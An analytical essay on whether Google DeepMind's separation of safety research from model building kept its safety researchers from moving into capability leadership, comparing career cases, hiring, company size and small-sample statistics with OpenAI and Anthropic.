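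In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking the information and say they followed the company's rules as they understood them. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he kept his managers informed. Wang says she opened an executive's sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes.

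Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the messages contained. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* compares them with the firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, also over an alleged leak that he disputed. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect its designs. The three researchers fear that colleagues will now avoid outside safety groups. This could happen even if the company's account is entirely correct, because people who are unsure what is allowed tend to be overly cautious.

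Losing outside contacts would matter because safety staff without a veto often depend on them. Executives find it harder to dismiss a warning that METR can repeat in public. OpenAI later said it had run a trial in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff much the same access as its own employees but told employees not to share model architectures. A model's architecture helps determine whether anyone can read its reasoning, one of the fired researchers' main concerns.

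## Whether the structure explains the difference

Dario Amodei is a clear case of drift at OpenAI. Google DeepMind's only probable case, Anca Dragan, came after the company had started to bring safety and model building together. The earlier separation might explain this difference, but these cases don't establish that it does.

The argument is that DeepMind kept its safety researchers away from building its main models, so they didn't gain the skills, credit or authority that lead to a capability post, and fewer of them drifted into capability work than would have otherwise.

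### Testing the steps

DeepMind's two alignment subteams help test whether separation kept people away from model building, because in 2022 they had the same employer and were recruiting in the same city. The Alignment Team worked largely apart from the developers, while the Scalable Alignment Team trained large models. A much larger share of Sparrow's authors than of the sixteen-person cohort went on to work on the first Gemini. This fits the claim, but DeepMind didn't assign people to the two teams at random, and someone who enjoyed training large models would have applied to the team that trained them.

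The link between model building and promotion is weaker. Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike both had plenty of experience with large models and stayed in safety. Dragan got much of her experience before she joined Google. In her 2025 talk, she described a career spent improving systems' scores on some measure, first for a robot's arm, then virtual assistants, self-driving cars and Gemini. Building models at DeepMind was therefore not enough to make someone a capability leader, and it was not strictly necessary.

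It may still have helped with credit and authority. By December 2025 Dragan had been responsible for Gemini's safety training for almost two years, so the other developers had seen her work. The head of a team that only published papers would have found it harder to win their confidence.

Separation also can't have prevented drift among people who didn't want capability jobs. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, a transcript of his 80,000 Hours interview, Shah said that if he had to change careers, he would most like to work on a safety scorecard like AI Lab Watch or find ways for AI governance to move faster, neither of which involves building models. If many of his colleagues feel the same way, few of them would have drifted into capability work under any structure.

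### Experienced leaders and a large company

Google had little need to promote safety researchers because it already had people who had been building large systems for decades. In August 2026, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's technical leads, left with two other Google veterans to start the company Discovery Loop. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*, Dean said the founders had worked together for 14 to 30 years. OpenAI was about three years old when Amodei became its research director, so nobody there could have had that much seniority.

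These departures make the explanation easier to test. David Silver had left in February and Noam Shazeer in June, so Google lost several of its most senior AI researchers within a year. If the veterans were holding safety researchers back, some safety researchers should now move up. Google gave the top job to another veteran, Koray Kavukcuoglu, which suggests it still has veterans to promote. Dragan was promoted before any of these people left, so the veterans hadn't held everyone back.

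Google's size may matter even more. The paper on the first Gemini lists more than a thousand people, and only three had posts that clearly fit the definition of capability leadership. Suppose Google had filled those three posts by lottery from 1,000 people, 30 of whom were safety researchers. The chance of at least one safety researcher getting a post would have been

1 − 0.97³ ≈ 0.09

At a company of 100 people with the same 30 safety researchers, it would have been

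1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

No company chooses its leaders this way, but the example shows that size alone could produce a large difference in drift, even if nothing keeps safety researchers out. Amodei rose while OpenAI was small, and he and his colleagues got their posts at Anthropic by founding it. If size is the main reason, drift should become rarer at both companies as they grow, however they organise their safety teams. Mia Glaese's promotion at OpenAI in 2026 may be a counterexample, since the company was already large, but it isn't clear that her job includes directing post-training.

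### Hiring and distance

DeepMind may also have hired people who were less likely to drift into capability work. Farquhar and Shah write that ASAT wants recruits who believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's survival. Applicants whose earlier jobs don't show this have to explain why they want to change direction. But Amodei was also worried about AI's dangers, and he still became a leader of capability work.

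People who share the worry can disagree about what to do. Anthropic's founders thought that safety research needed frontier models, so they saw building them as part of their work. Farquhar and Shah say that conceptual arguments about future systems guide their team more than they guide the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who prefers that kind of work has less reason to want to run pre-training.

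The best test of the hiring explanation is to follow people who change employers. Leike has stayed in safety at three companies with different structures, which suggests that his own preferences mattered more than the structures did. However, the effects of hiring and separation are hard to distinguish, because a team that doesn't build models attracts people who don't want to build them. Separation may have reduced drift partly by affecting who applied.

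Distance is a poor explanation for the years before the merger. DeepMind's safety teams were in London, far from Google's product teams in California, but DeepMind was training its own large models and some of the London safety researchers helped. Distance may matter more now. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Mountain View in the year before his promotion, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*. But ASAT has also spread out, and in early 2025 Google DeepMind was offering most of the team's jobs in San Francisco, Mountain View or London. If distance keeps safety researchers from moving into Gemini jobs, ASAT's members in California should make that move more often than those in London.

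### Drift that happened elsewhere

Separation could have changed where safety researchers went to do capability work without reducing how many made the switch. A safety researcher at DeepMind who wanted to build models could resign and do it elsewhere. Google's safety research would still have lost that person, and the world would have just as much capability work.

Amodei's career shows how a count by company can mislead. He did safety research at Google Brain before he joined OpenAI, where he was promoted, so the company he counts toward depends on whether you count people by where they started or where they were promoted. Brain had no separate AGI safety team, so his departure from Brain isn't evidence about DeepMind's structure.

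Several of Sparrow's lead authors also went to OpenAI, but their known 2024 papers there were about safety. Google's capability researchers leave for rivals too. Shazeer went to OpenAI in the same month that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic. A safety researcher's move to a rival is therefore weak evidence that they left because of DeepMind's structure.

Irving and Leike, the only two people in the cohort known to have left DeepMind, did not take capability jobs. The claim would be more convincing if most of the safety researchers who left had done so. Anyone in the cohort who did must be among those whose later careers are unknown.

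### What a small sample can show

Suppose someone traced 30 of DeepMind's safety researchers and found that none had become a capability leader. To see how strongly this suggests that drift is rare, let *p* be the chance that any one researcher becomes a capability leader. If their careers are independent, the chance that none of the 30 does is (1 − *p*)³⁰.

The higher *p* is, the more surprising it would be to find nobody. Statisticians usually put the upper limit at the value of *p* that would give this result only 5% of the time:

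(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

So the true rate could be as high as about 10%. A common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of people, gives exactly 10% here. At that rate, about four people on a team of 40 would become capability leaders, which would be a lot of drift. For the nine people in the real cohort who did safety research and have a known later role, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 28%.

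The figures for the rivals would be just as uncertain. Imagine that three of 30 safety researchers at another company became capability leaders, compared with none of 30 at DeepMind. If the employer made no difference, the chance that all three would come from the other company is

30/60 × 29/59 × 28/58 ≈ 0.12

or about one in eight. Even a score of three to nil is weak evidence. It becomes weaker still if the three left together to found a company and took its top jobs, because their careers then depended on a single decision. If they count as one case, the chance that it would come from the other company is one in two.

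The real comparison has the same problem. Amodei is the only clear case of drift at either rival, and he held a leadership post at both. If he had stayed at Google in 2016, OpenAI and Anthropic might have no clear case. Shah also guessed in 2025 that Anthropic's safety team was substantially larger than his own. If he was right, Anthropic could produce more capability leaders even if its safety researchers moved into those roles at the same rate.

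### Before and after 2024

Google has brought its safety researchers closer to Gemini since 2024, which makes it possible to compare the company before and after the change. The explanations predict different staff movements.

| Explanation | What should happen as safety staff work more closely with Gemini |
| --- | --- |
| Separation prevented drift | Drift rises after a year or two, mainly among people who work with Gemini teams |
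| Experienced leaders held the posts | Little changes until those leaders leave, and then people from many teams move up |
| Google is very large | Little changes |
| The team hired people who didn't want capability jobs | Existing staff stay, but newer recruits may drift if the team hires differently |
| London was too far away | Staff in California move into Gemini jobs more often than staff in London |
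| Drift moved to other companies | More people take capability jobs inside Google, and fewer leave to take them elsewhere |

The timing of Dragan's promotion fits the first prediction. But Google recruited her from outside as a leader, so her career provides little evidence about what happens to ordinary members of a safety team. Shah has worked more closely with Gemini's developers and has stayed in safety.

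Newer staff may provide better evidence. Google (2026) advertised in June for a safety researcher in post-training who would "own the path from research to production". Anyone who does that for a few years will have the skills and credit that DeepMind's earlier safety researchers supposedly lacked. If the separation explanation is right, some of these newer researchers should be running larger parts of post-training by about 2028.

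Too much else has changed since 2024 for a simple comparison to show whether the structure explains the difference. Several of Gemini's leaders left, Google came under pressure to catch up with its rivals, and ASAT began to hire more engineers, and any of these changes could increase drift.

A comparison within ASAT would avoid some of these problems. The Deep Alignment researchers work directly with Gemini teams, while those who study debate mostly do not. Both groups have the same employer and senior leaders. If contact with model building causes drift, the Deep Alignment researchers should drift more. But ASAT's researchers mostly choose their own projects, so people who already wanted to build models may have chosen Deep Alignment.

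The test will also take time. Suppose that the closer ties give each member of a 40-person team a 2% chance of drifting every year. The chance of seeing no drift at all in the first two years would be

0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 0.20

so one such team in five would appear unaffected.

So far, it seems that separation limited the Alignment Team's experience of building models and may have kept a few people out of capabilities roles. Google's size and its supply of experienced staff would probably have produced most of the difference even without the separation.

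### Whether safety teams should sit inside model development

Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* satirizes how close AI safety researchers and AI developers are. It imagines oil companies and environmental campaigners as one happy community that goes to the same parties, until Greta Thunberg gets bored and becomes a coal baron. The satire describes the drift from safety work to development well, but the comparison is a little unfair, because campaigning against coal doesn't teach anyone to run a mine, whereas safety research on language models uses many of the same skills as building them.

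Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'* argues for spreading safety work across the company. It says that safety is important enough to be everyone's job, and that the head of a single alignment team may come to think the whole organisation should answer to them. It points out that OpenAI has no "Supercapabilities" team, because making AI smarter is part of the whole company's purpose. But capability work doesn't need a special team to protect it, since customers and launch dates already push everyone towards it. The essay also lists Google among the companies that broke up their separate safety teams, although ASAT still exists.

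A reader replying on Hyperdimensional defended a separate team with its own charter. Such a team can't make the rest of the company use its work, the reader argued, but it would be worth having if it made even one important contribution that people busy with a product would have missed. Farquhar and Shah partly support both sides. They think it plausible that nobody else would have done much of ASAT's work, but they admit that focusing on future systems probably made the team late to some useful work on current ones.

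Others object to safety researchers working at these companies at all. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes Oliver Habryka's worry that Anthropic's plan amounts to doing a lot of capabilities research to get "a seat at the table" and then being more careful than others. Keeping the safety team separate would answer only part of this objection, because the company would still build the models.

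In a reply, *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?*, a commenter argued that safety researchers inside a company can at least see what is going on, and thought it would be bad to isolate capability researchers from people who worry about safety. The benefit of that contact may be small. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds. Shah recalls that all but one named an improvement in AI's abilities, such as GPT-4. This doesn't prove that their safety colleagues had no effect, since people often misjudge what persuaded them, and many of those colleagues were working on something else at the time.
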